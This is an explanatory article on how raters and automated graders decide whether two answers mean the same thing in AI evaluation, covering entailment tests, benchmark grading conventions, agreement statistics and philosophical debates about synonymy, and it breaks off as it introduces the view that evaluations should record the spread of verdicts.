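# Disagreement about whether two answers mean the same thing, and its effect on AI evaluation

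## What it takes for two answers to mean the same

Two texts are semantically equivalent if they mean the same thing. In AI evaluation, the texts are usually two answers to the same question. A language model seldom words an answer exactly as the tester expected, so a judge, either a person or another program, has to decide whether answers such as "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as the same. Most of these decisions are easy, but careful people disagree about the hard ones.

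In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example of the harder kind. They asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B several times when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service. One answer gave only the year, 1998, and two others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. A program that grouped the answers by meaning separated the year from the dates, and so counted the model as unsure of its answer. Farquhar and colleagues consider this grouping a mistake, because the difference between the date and the year was probably irrelevant to the question, but they add that the split would have been correct in some contexts.

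Two readers could easily disagree about this pair. Someone who wants to know roughly when British satellite television went digital learns the same thing from either answer, but someone checking a contract that ran from the day of the launch can use only the second. Neither reader has misread anything, and both answers can be true together. This is a contested pair, meaning that careful, informed raters disagree about whether its two answers are equivalent. Whether a given verdict is a mistake depends on the criterion. Calling these two answers equivalent is a false match if answers must agree to the day, and calling them different is a false mismatch if agreement to the year is enough.

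Four tasks in AI evaluation depend on judging whether two answers mean the same thing. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, stores a reference answer to each question, and a judge decides whether the model's answer matches it. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), for instance, when an answer's wording differs from the human references, a judge model scores it between 0 and 1 and reserves the top score for mutual equivalence. Developers also use such verdicts as rewards in training. A verifier, which is an automated judge, compares the model's answers with a reference, and the training procedure makes the rewarded answers more likely. Anyone who removes duplicates from a collection of answers, or counts how many different answers a model can produce, must decide which ones repeat each other. Researchers also estimate how unsure a model is by asking it one question several times and grouping the replies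 by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues did this to compute semantic entropy, which rises as the replies spread over more meanings.

### Entailment in one direction and in both

The usual precise definition of "means the same" builds on a simpler relation, entailment. Text A entails text B if a reader who accepts A would conclude that B is true. For example, "BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998" entails "BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998". The second sentence does not entail the first, because a reader who knows only the year cannot tell the exact date.

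Under the standard definition, which the guidelines to NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) repeat, one text entails another if a typical human reader of the first would infer that the second is most likely true. (NIST is the US standards institute, which ran the contest for entailment programs.) *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, explains how this differs from logical implication. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France", although the inference requires knowing that Paris is in France, which neither sentence states. "Most of the passengers survived" entails that some died, although strictly the first sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Conversely, some logical implications are not textual entailments. A contradiction logically implies every sentence, and the axioms of arithmetic imply theorems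 that no ordinary reader could derive from them.

Korman and colleagues would change the standard definition of entailment to what a typical reader would be justified in inferring, because many sound inferences never occur to readers. They also make entailment relative to a group of readers. A chemist, unlike most people, can infer "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green". Because the definition depends on the reader, it leaves some room for disagreement.

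Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the data set that made large-scale work on NLI possible. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). This produced some 570,000 labelled pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the data set's single verdict on the pair. Of these pairs, 98% received a gold label, and 58% had the same label from all five workers. Bowman and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreement partly to the limits of crowdsourcing and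 partly to uncertainty inherent in the task.

Some of that uncertainty arises because the wording doesn't show whether two sentences are about the same event. In an example Bowman and colleagues describe, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they are about one event, but are neutral if they are about two boats. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by tying both sentences to one photographed scene. A shared question has much the same effect on answers. "1998" and "1999" contradict each other only because both answer a question about a single launch.

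Two texts are equivalent if each entails the other, a test known as bidirectional entailment. Much later work on uncertainty builds on the version in *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023). Their program runs an NLI model on two answers in both orders and returns "equivalent" only if the model outputs "entailment" both times. The team labelled 300 generated answers by hand, and the program matched their labels 92.7% of the time for one question set and 95.5% for another. These figures don't measure how often another careful labeller would have disagreed with the team.

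The test counts the two BSkyB answers as different, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998". This is stricter than many readers would be. Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule when they checked claims in machine-written biographies, partly because the NLI model they had chosen there missed some true entailments. Under that rule, two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. The BSkyB answers would then count as the same, so the paper's two tests give opposite results on its own example.

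Kuhn and colleagues treat sameness of meaning as an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense, which requires three properties:

- It is reflexive: every answer means the same as itself.
- It is symmetric: if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A.
- It is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive divides any set of answers into groups, with each answer in exactly one group. This division, called a partition, makes it possible to count the different meanings in the set. Actual verdicts on whether two answers mean the same do not always have all three properties, and transitivity is the one most likely to fail.

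### Why the question belongs in the comparison

"Paris" on its own entails nothing, because a name is neither true nor false. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it is a claim that entails "The capital of France is Paris" and is entailed by it. Kuhn and colleagues therefore attach the question to each answer before comparing the answers.

The question can also make two phrases equivalent as answers when they would otherwise differ in meaning. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers". A school is not a teacher, but the two phrases mean the same thing as answers to the question of what types of teachers were retiring the most.

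Sometimes the question doesn't specify how precise the answer must be, as with "when" in the BSkyB example. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They wanted each question to have a single, indisputable answer, so they told the question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". This works for a benchmark whose makers control the wording, but people using a model in ordinary life still ask "when".

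Grading against a reference often requires something weaker than equivalence. Bulian and colleagues deliberately define a one-way relation, in which a candidate answer deserves credit if it contains at least the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessive. The grade can then depend on which answer is the reference. Under SimpleQA's grading rules, an answer is correct if it fully contains the reference and does not contradict it, so "1 October 1998" passes when the reference is "1998". If the two are swapped, "1998" neither contains the full date nor contradicts it. It therefore counts as "not attempted", unless the grader decides that the question asked only for a year, in which case the grader must ignore the extra detail in the reference.

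Other graders mark the swapped case differently. *Cortex* (2026) uses a prompt for SimpleQA questions that lists incomplete answers as incorrect, so a bare "1998" would probably count as wrong. The grader prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference. The year does none of these for the full date, and the prompt does not allow "not attempted" for a real attempt, so the answer is again wrong. The same answer could earn between 0.80 and 0.94 on the *SAGE-QA* scale, the band for large overlap with a meaningful omission. All of these rules are reasonable, but a model that knew only the year would get different marks depending on which was used.

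### Measuring how far raters agree

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, is the obvious measure of how much they disagree, but it can be badly misleading when one verdict is rare. Ron Artstein gives the example of a task in which annotators look for gene-renaming passages in a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 qualify. If two annotators each marked 200 items and had none in common, they would still agree that 98% of the text contains no such passage.

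Answer matching has a milder form of the same problem because on many benchmarks most pairs of answers clearly match or clearly differ. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs as follows.

| | Rater B: same | Rater B: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: same | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: different | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.80. But each rater says "same" 80% of the time. If they handed out verdicts at that rate without looking at the pairs, both would say "same" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both would say "different" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

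κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the verdicts had been balanced, with 40 pairs that both raters called the same and 40 that both called different, raw agreement would again be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. The correction for chance is more a convention than a description of how people judge, since few raters guess at random when unsure.

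Kappa in this form needs two raters who have both judged every item. Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect if someone pooled all the verdicts and paired them at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha works for any number of raters and can be calculated when some ratings are missing. Bulian and colleagues needed both properties because, in one part of their data, 6,062 of the 8,565 items had a single rating and the rest had two, three or four. Two ratings drawn at random from the same item agreed 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.84, above the 0.8 that researchers customarily require. The two figures are close because the raters called 55% of all answer pairs equivalent, which puts chance agreement near one half.

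For the 100 pairs in the table, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. The two measures can differ more when one rater is more lenient than the other. If rater A had said "same" and rater B "different" on all 20 disputed pairs, kappa would rise to 0.41, because raters with different habits are expected to agree less often by chance. Alpha would stay at 0.378, because it treats the raters as interchangeable. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a graded scale like that of *SAGE-QA* a gap between 1.00 and 0.95 counts for less than a gap between 1.00 and 0.20. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted measures like this may suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

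No such coefficient shows why the raters disagreed. In the example of 100 pairs, they might have been tired and made mistakes on 20 easy ones, or they might have read everything carefully and disagreed only on pairs like the BSkyB answers. Kappa is 0.375 in both cases, but how an evaluator should respond to the disagreement depends on which explanation is closer to the truth.

There are three views on disagreement between raters about whether two answers mean the same thing. The first is that each pair has a right verdict, and most disagreement is error that clearer instructions and more careful raters would remove. The second is that raters differ because nobody has told them what the verdict is for, and that the pair has a definite answer once they know. The third is that the disagreement is itself worth measuring, and that an evaluation should store the share of raters who gave each verdict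 (the label distribution) instead of a single gold label.

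## The view that there is one right verdict and disagreement is mostly error

If most disagreement is error, a split vote usually means that someone has missed the right verdict, and checking will show who. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept this for some tasks and reject it for others. Where they accept it, they call the disagreement noise and recommend clearer guidelines, practice rounds for raters, and small pilot studies in which someone investigates each disagreement.

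A check on SimpleQA shows how common such slips are. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 questions after two others had agreed on the answers, and an automated grader marked 56 of the new answers wrong. The team reviewed these by hand and found that the grader had wrongly rejected 15. In another seven, the third person had answered incompletely, for example by giving only a year when the question also asked for the month, and in six they had contradicted the source they cited. The other 28, half of the total, exposed real faults in the benchmark, such as a question that didn't specify driving or flying distance, or one about a car's appearance at an exhibition where it had appeared in two different years. Someone who holds the error view can count many of these as errors too, since a better question would have prevented them.

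### Four questions in place of one

The best evidence that careful wording helps raters agree on answer matching comes from Bulian and colleagues. They took questions from SQuAD, a benchmark about Wikipedia passages, and paired reference answers with model answers that didn't match any reference exactly. At first they asked raters whether the second answer could replace the first. This often confused raters, so the researchers wrote the exact criterion into the question. They also kept the word "equivalence" out of the task because raters might interpret it differently.

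Each rater saw the question, the passage and both answers, and then worked through up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the second answer completely different?
2. Would it give the person asking at least the same information as the first, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

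A "yes" to question 1 or 2 ended the rating. The pair counted as equivalent if the rater answered "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. Raters used questions 3 and 4 to record what was wrong with a candidate that had failed.

The team collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 answer pairs. None of the pairs matched exactly, so a program that accepted only exact matches would have wrongly rejected the 55% that raters called equivalent. BiDAF, the weakest of three models the team scored, was 72% correct by exact matching and 83% correct by the human verdicts. When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed more than 88% of the time.

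That agreement and the corresponding alpha of 0.84 come from a small part of the data. For about 86% of the data set, the gold label is one person's verdict. Where raters differed, the team took the majority verdict and settled the few ties at random. This is sensible if the dissenters were mistaken, but we can't tell from the votes alone whether they were.

The relation that Bulian and colleagues call "answer equivalence" is not symmetric, so it is not an equivalence relation. One question asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference answer is "location", and the candidate adds that the city lies where several large floral regions meet. The candidate passes because the extra detail is relevant. If the longer answer were the reference, "location" would fail for leaving that detail out. The high alpha therefore shows that raters agree on whether one answer can replace another,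 a narrower question than whether the two mean the same.

More recent grading studies also report high agreement. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, human verdicts on 150 answers reached an alpha of 0.89. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), two of the paper's authors graded answers from one model under the same written guidelines. Their kappa was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions but 0.75 on questions chosen for their ambiguity. Carelessness doesn't easily explain the drop, since the same two people graded both sets.

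### What guidelines and discussion can settle

Detailed instructions can greatly increase agreement, even where a short definition does not. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.20 in the group asked for their personal feeling, 0.15 in the group given a short definition, and 0.78 in the group given full guidelines.

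Hate speech is more divisive than matching answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The experiment also doesn't show that people in the first two groups were wrong, and Röttger and colleagues don't argue that they were. They describe guidelines as a way to make annotators apply one belief that the makers of the data have chosen. Once the makers have chosen it, though, they should treat any disagreement as a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work.

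Raters still disagree on some cases even with good instructions, and the usual remedy is adjudication, in which the raters discuss their split verdicts or another person decides. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, make the strongest case for this. They studied four data sets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another, including PAWS, a set of possible paraphrases. They had several language models relabel samples of the data. Where the models contradicted the original label, two of the researchers judged the example independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

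Before discussion, the two experts agreed on 75.7% of 222 examples, with a kappa of 0.486. Discussion reduced their disagreements from 54 to 15, which raised agreement to 93.2% and kappa to 0.851. Judged by the final verdicts, 6.2% of the original labels were wrong in the PAWS sample and 21.2% in the sample from BEGIN, a set of dialogue replies. Some were clearly wrong. One source text calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the original label marks the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it. Untrained crowd workers did far worse than the experts, with a kappa of 0.07 on 400 examples, hardly better than chance.

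These figures are good evidence that much recorded disagreement is error, but weaker evidence that the experts' final verdicts were all correct. Two people may agree after talking because one noticed an oversight or because one gave way. If a second pair of experts adjudicated the same cases independently and reached the same verdicts, the first explanation would be much more likely.

Other researchers drop disputed pairs instead of settling them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) introduces a test for verifiers, built from 200 mathematical answers on which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. Two people judged each answer against its reference, with "I don't know" as an option, and the team kept the 168 cases on which both gave the same judgment. Dropping the other 32 matters little if the disagreements came from human error, but if those pairs were open to dispute,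 the test leaves out the cases where a verifier's verdict is most questionable.

### The Dawid and Skene model

The error view also has a precise statistical form. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which different doctors may record different answers for the same patient, and showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates even though nobody knows the true answers. In answer matching, each pair would have a hidden true label, "same" or "different", and each rater would have two error rates, one for false matches and one for false mismatches.

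Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time, whichever label is true, and that before they vote the pair is equally likely to be "same" or "different". Two say "same" and one says "different". The probability of those votes under each label is:

If the true label is "same": 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

If the true label is "different": 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

The votes are nine times as likely if the right verdict is "same", so the majority verdict is right with probability 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9. The dissenting vote cancels one of the other two, leaving as much evidence as a single rater would give. Three matching votes would raise the probability to 0.9986.

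The same arithmetic supports adjudication. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the raters would split on about 270, and the majority would be wrong on 27 of those. The raters would all agree on the other 730 and be wrong on one of them. An adjudicator who looked only at the split votes would therefore see 27 of the 28 wrong labels.

In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance. The calculation can start from provisional labels, such as the majority verdicts, and estimate each rater's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to work out new probabilities for the labels, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. The result can overturn a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three raters choose category 1, but the third is more accurate and category 2 is four times as common as category 1. The probability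 that category 1 is correct is only 0.11.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The model assumes that every pair has a true label and that, given this label, the raters' errors are independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplified version of reality that has still proved very useful. Either assumption can fail, and a failure leaves signs in the votes.

Annotators' errors are not independent when some items are harder than others. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project to mark names in text, in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Such items can produce unanimous wrong labels, which an adjudicator who checks only split votes will miss. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, looked for this effect in entailment verdicts from nearly 200 crowd workers. They fitted the Dawid and Skene model and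 used it to simulate new votes, which had more near-even splits and less agreement than the real ones. Letting items differ in difficulty brought the simulation closer to the data, although none of the 18 models they tried reproduced the spread of votes per item well.

Errors are also dependent when several raters share a habit. Torrance (1994) found that the estimates then usually overstate the accuracy of the dependent raters and understate that of any independent raters. For example, if four raters accept a year wherever the reference has a full date, while a fifth follows written instructions to reject it, the model is likely to attribute the disagreement to errors by the fifth, because the other four agree.

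The clearest sign that some pairs have no true label would be votes that stay evenly divided however many people are asked. If raters are right 90% of the time, about 90 out of 100 should choose the true label, and a vote of 55 to 45 should almost never happen. Few data sets have enough raters to check this, but ChaosNLI does, with 100 verdicts per item. The formula can mislead because it still produces near-certain odds when its assumptions are false. A researcher who estimated 90% accuracy from other pairs and applied it to a vote of 55 to 45 would calculate odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of the majority.

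A related sign would be stable camps, where the same people always accept "1998" for "1 October 1998" and the others always reject it. The model can describe such votes quite well by giving one camp a high rate of false matches. But it has to treat one camp as wrong, usually the smaller one.

### A fixed rule as a convention

Defenders of a single verdict can argue that a benchmark needs a fixed rule, even if some pairs of answers have no true label and the rule is partly a convention. A benchmark compares models, so it has to give the same mark for the same answer. Quiz competitions have used such rules for decades, and *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapted their rules to grade the answers of language models. One rule requires exact dates unless the question asks for an approximation. "2021" is therefore wrong as the date when Joe Biden became president if the reference is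 "Jan 20, 2021", and "1998" would also fail against the full date of the BSkyB launch.

Other graders have adopted similar conventions. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), "December" is wrong when the reference is "December 20", but "December 20, in Paris" is acceptable if the addition is not incorrect. The instructions in *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tell the judge that the reference is correct by definition and that dates must match at a required level of precision. Röttger and colleagues point out that a written rule lets outsiders see what the makers of the data decided and object to it.

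Quiz organisers also have a procedure for objections. According to *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019), the tournament director often decides a protest. Otherwise, someone writes a summary of the dispute that all parties accept. The summary goes, without the competitors' names, to experts both sides trust, who apply the rules. The paper proposes letting the developers of question-answering systems protest in the same way. This might be worthwhile because a first ruling can be mistaken. Judges on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* once ruled "endoscope" wrong because the expected answer was "laparoscope", but later reversed the ruling.

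The reply is good, but it changes what counts as an error. A rater who accepts "1998" has broken the benchmark's rule but may still have understood both answers perfectly. Rules also don't remove all disagreement. When Li and colleagues gave their rules to hired annotators, agreement (alpha) was 0.75 on the 6,626 examples that two people judged, and the researchers had to break the ties themselves.

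Strict rules can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Raters trained to reject "1998" could likewise reach a kappa of 1, and the model's score would still be too low for anyone who only wanted to know the year.

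## The view that sameness depends on the question and the purpose

On the purpose view, the question "Do these two answers mean the same?" is incomplete until someone says what the answers are for, so a strict grading rule suits some readers and not others. A complete version would be "Would either answer do equally well for a reader who wants to know roughly when British satellite television went digital?" Raters who assume different purposes can give opposite verdicts without contradicting each other, much as two people may disagree about whether a town is near until they learn that the visitor is walking.

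On this view, raters should be told the purpose of the comparison before they judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Collecting more votes wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because a majority would only show which purpose most raters had assumed. Different tasks would also need different standards. Someone removing duplicates from a collection may care whether two answers serve a user equally well, while someone measuring a model's uncertainty may care whether they assert the same fact.

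### Quine's circle

The philosophical case for this view starts from the difficulty of defining sameness of meaning. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacks the idea that some statements are "analytic", or true because of what they mean, whatever the facts. One supposed example is "No bachelor is married". Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" gives "No unmarried man is married", which is true by logic alone. But the replacement preserves the meaning only if the two expressions are synonymous, so Quine looks for an account of synonymy that doesn't already rely on analyticity.

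A dictionary can't supply a test for synonymy. Its editors define "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because they believe people already use the two alike, so the entry reports an existing synonymy. Quine then tries a substitution test, in which two expressions are synonymous if swapping one for the other never turns a true sentence into a false one. How strict this test is depends on the language. If the language can only describe which things a word applies to, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass, assuming that every animal with one has the other. Adding the word "necessarily" makes the test strict enough to separate them, since it is not true by meaning alone that all creatures with hearts have kidneys. But "necessarily" then has to mean "analytically", which is the notion that synonymy was supposed to explain. Quine compares this nearly circular argument to "a closed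 curve in space".

The entailment test for answers escapes this circle only by relying on what a typical reader would infer.

Quine also says that when people replace a loose expression with a sharper one for a particular task, two different replacements may serve the task equally well and still differ in other uses. For most purposes, he thinks, it is enough that two expressions apply to the same things. Answer graders routinely rely on this. "Scott" and "the author of *Waverley*", an example Quine takes from Bertrand Russell, differ in meaning, but either would do as an answer to "Who wrote *Ivanhoe*?" If the question is "Who wrote *Waverley*?", the second is useless, although it still names the right man. A grader therefore needs the question, as well as the two phrases, to decide whether one can replace the other.

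### Goodman on likeness of meaning

Nelson Goodman had already gone further in "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) summarises. Goodman starts from a term's extension, the set of things it applies to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" have the same extension, because neither applies to anything, yet they differ in meaning. He therefore also compares the extensions of compounds built from each term. Some pictures are unicorn-pictures but not centaur-pictures, so these compounds have different extensions, and Goodman concludes that "unicorn" and "centaur" differ in meaning.

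This test separates every pair of terms. Even "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ, because the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" counts as a bachelor-description but not as an unmarried-man-description. Anyone can build a similar phrase for any two terms. Goodman accepts that no two different expressions are strictly synonymous, but he holds that some are closer in meaning than others. Two terms separated only by such contrived phrases are closer in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur", which differ in more interesting ways.

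This makes likeness a matter of degree, but it doesn't make likeness relative to a purpose. The purpose view also requires the premise that which differences are interesting depends on what someone wants the words for. That premise is plausible for the BSkyB answers, where the exact day matters only to the reader with the contract.

### Grice and Strawson's reply

*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956), the best-known reply to Quine, points out that people who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree about where to apply them, even to new examples. When people agree about an open-ended range of cases, the words must mark some distinction, whether or not anyone can define it. The case is even stronger for "means the same as", which belongs to ordinary speech. If that phrase were senseless, talk of correct and incorrect translation would be senseless too. Talk of a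 sentence having a meaning would also be senseless, because two sentences are synonymous if every true answer to "What does it mean?" for one is also true for the other.

Grice and Strawson also think that Quine sets too high a standard for explaining a word. Perhaps nobody can define "morally wrong" without related words such as "blameworthy", but few people would therefore call it senseless. Examples can explain a notion where definitions fail. Suppose a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a piece of advanced logic. We wouldn't believe him, but the child could prove us wrong by expounding it. If he says instead that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally, we stop understanding him, and nothing the child did could show that he was right.

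According to the encyclopedia's article on Goodman, a 1947 letter of his contains an answer to this. He said in it that he couldn't tell whether a given sentence was analytic, because he lacked even implicit criteria. His report is weak evidence against a practice many people share. For instance, Bulian and colleagues' raters usually agreed on whether one answer could replace another.

Grice and Strawson seem to defeat the extreme claim that nothing ever means the same as anything else, but the purpose view does not depend on that claim. It needs only the claim that the ordinary notion of sameness is unclear for some pairs of answers, and that those pairs have to be decided by how the answers will be used. Grice and Strawson leave room for this, since they accept that a real distinction can have unclear cases and observe that people "hesitate over more or less the same cases".

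### Learning a benchmark's unstated conventions

The same issue comes up in grading mathematics. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ by less than 0.002. These are different answers if a problem asks for exact computation, but a grader could accept one for the other in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π. The people who label answers as correct or incorrect make assumptions of this kind without writing them down, and AutoVerifier is a method for recovering those assumptions from a verifier's repeated errors.

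The system starts from 5,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a label. It runs its current verifier on all of them, collects the cases where the verdict contradicts the label, and groups these by type of answer and type of error. For each recurring pattern, a language model drafts a "rule card" that specifies when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain. The card also lists examples that support the rule and similar cases that the rule must not get wrong.

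One card came from a question that asked for a torque in newton metres. The reference was "6.79Nm" and the model answered "6.79". The rule accepts the bare number because the question specifies the unit, but it abstains in some cases, such as when the answer contains several final numbers. Another card came from a question about corn genetics, where the reference was "AaCCRr" and the answer was "AaCCrr". Ignoring capitalization is harmless for most words but would wrongly equate these genotypes, so the new rule treats them as different.

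Rules that a program can apply exactly become code. The others become guidance in the prompt of a fallback model, GPT-5.4-Mini, which judges every case on which the code abstains. Before adopting a piece of code, the system checks four things:

- The code gives the right label on the supporting examples.
- It gives the right label or abstains on the similar cases.
- It covers something that the existing rules don't.
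- It causes no new errors when the system reruns it on the whole pool.

Only 20 of 200 archived candidates passed these checks. When Zhao and colleagues required correct results only on the supporting examples, 95 passed, with 286 failures on the similar cases.

On four benchmarks with 8,295 examples in total, the finished verifier agreed with the stored labels 93.05% of the time on average, compared with 91.29% for the same model and prompt without the code. The code decided 2,665 cases by itself and never contradicted a label. In 149 of those cases, the prompt alone would have given the wrong verdict.

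This is decent evidence that labellers' unstated conventions are regular enough for a program to learn. But much of the gain has little to do with purpose. Removing the rules for invalid or self-contradictory outputs lowered accuracy the most, by 0.43 percentage points, while removing those for numbers and units lowered it by 0.26. The method also learns the labellers' purpose, which may not be the user's. If the labellers had accepted rounded values everywhere, the rules would too, even for a user who needed an exact one.

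### Paraphrases in news interviews

Raters can disagree even when they have the context and a careful definition. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, studied paraphrases that depend on the situation, such as one person saying "That book is mine" and another replying "That book is yours". They define a context-dependent paraphrase as two pieces of text that are at least approximately equivalent in a given situation, but not necessarily in others. In one of their examples, a guest on a news programme says it will be his 20th time as a television commentator on a papal mass, and the host replies that the guest has been doing this for a while.

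Raters read a guest's statement and the host's reply, along with the speakers' names and a summary of the interview. They decided whether the host had paraphrased any part of the statement and, if so, highlighted the words. They first took a 15-minute course in which they had to classify each practice example correctly before moving on. The course taught them, among other things, to reject replies that add the host's own conclusion. Only about half of those who finished the course passed its checks.

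Wegmann and colleagues collected 5,581 verdicts on 600 pairs, divided into three samples. Agreement was low in all of them.

| Sample | Pairs | Paraphrases by majority vote | Average verdicts per pair | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced between paraphrases and non-paraphrases | 100 | 54 | 20.1 | 0.32 |
| Random | 100 | 13 | 5.7 | 0.23 |
| Chosen to contain many paraphrases | 400 | 254 | 7.5 | 0.19 |

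The lower two figures probably understate agreement. In those samples, the researchers collected more verdicts on pairs that had already divided the raters, which gives disputed pairs more weight in alpha. The balanced sample doesn't have this problem because every pair had 20 or 21 raters, although the researchers deliberately included difficult pairs. Its alpha of 0.32 is still far below the 0.84 that Bulian and colleagues reported for answer matching.

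Carelessness explains little of this. Wegmann and colleagues reviewed 100 verdicts from the random sample and judged 90% of them at least plausible. That standard is lenient, because opposite verdicts on a pair can both be plausible, but the result suggests that most raters were paying attention. Even the lead author, an expert, sometimes reached a different verdict when rating the same pairs again after a week while developing the task.

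A defender of the purpose view could reply that the raters had a definition of paraphrase but didn't know how anyone would use their verdicts. Someone training counsellors might want to know whether a reply shows that the speaker was listening, whereas a reporter might want to know whether the guest would stand by the host's wording. Stating one of these aims might well have raised agreement. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same pairs and telling each group a different purpose. If the view is right, raters should agree much more within groups than between them.

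### What a stated purpose leaves open

Knowing the purpose helps most in deciding how precise an answer must be. If an engineer needs three significant figures, 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π both round to 4.14, but at four figures they are 4.140 and 4.142, which don't match.

It is hard to say how many disputes a stated purpose could settle. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases in which their fallback model still disagreed with the benchmark label, and attributed 27 to the verifier and 53 to annotation problems or ambiguity. The 53 include references that were too vague, which a stated purpose might have fixed, and labels that were probably wrong.

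Differences in background knowledge are harder to remove. In the interview study, a guest says that his wife "is going through the same thing", and the host replies that she is also looking for work. The two statements match only for someone who knows what the guest is going through, which a summary of the interview can supply. For other pairs, the verdict depends on what the reader of the answer already knows. A chemist would recognise the chemical name and formula as the same, for example, but a beginner would not. The purpose would then have to include the audience, and raters could still disagree about what that audience knows.

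Stating the purpose may not resolve disagreement when the wording is vague. In another interview, the guest says that maybe the money will help, and the host replies, "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." The host could be cautiously agreeing, or hinting that the money won't help but will at least do no harm. Nine of 20 trained raters called the reply a paraphrase. Telling them to judge only whether the host agreed with the guest would make the question clearer, but they would still have to guess what the host meant.

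## The view that evaluations should record the spread of verdicts

A majority vote would label the "It can't hurt" reply "not a paraphrase", the same gold label as a pair that all 20 raters rejected, even though the verdict would have flipped if two raters had changed their minds. On the view that disagreement is worth measuring, the nine-to-eleven split is information about the wording and its readers, and an evaluation loses it by storing only a single label.

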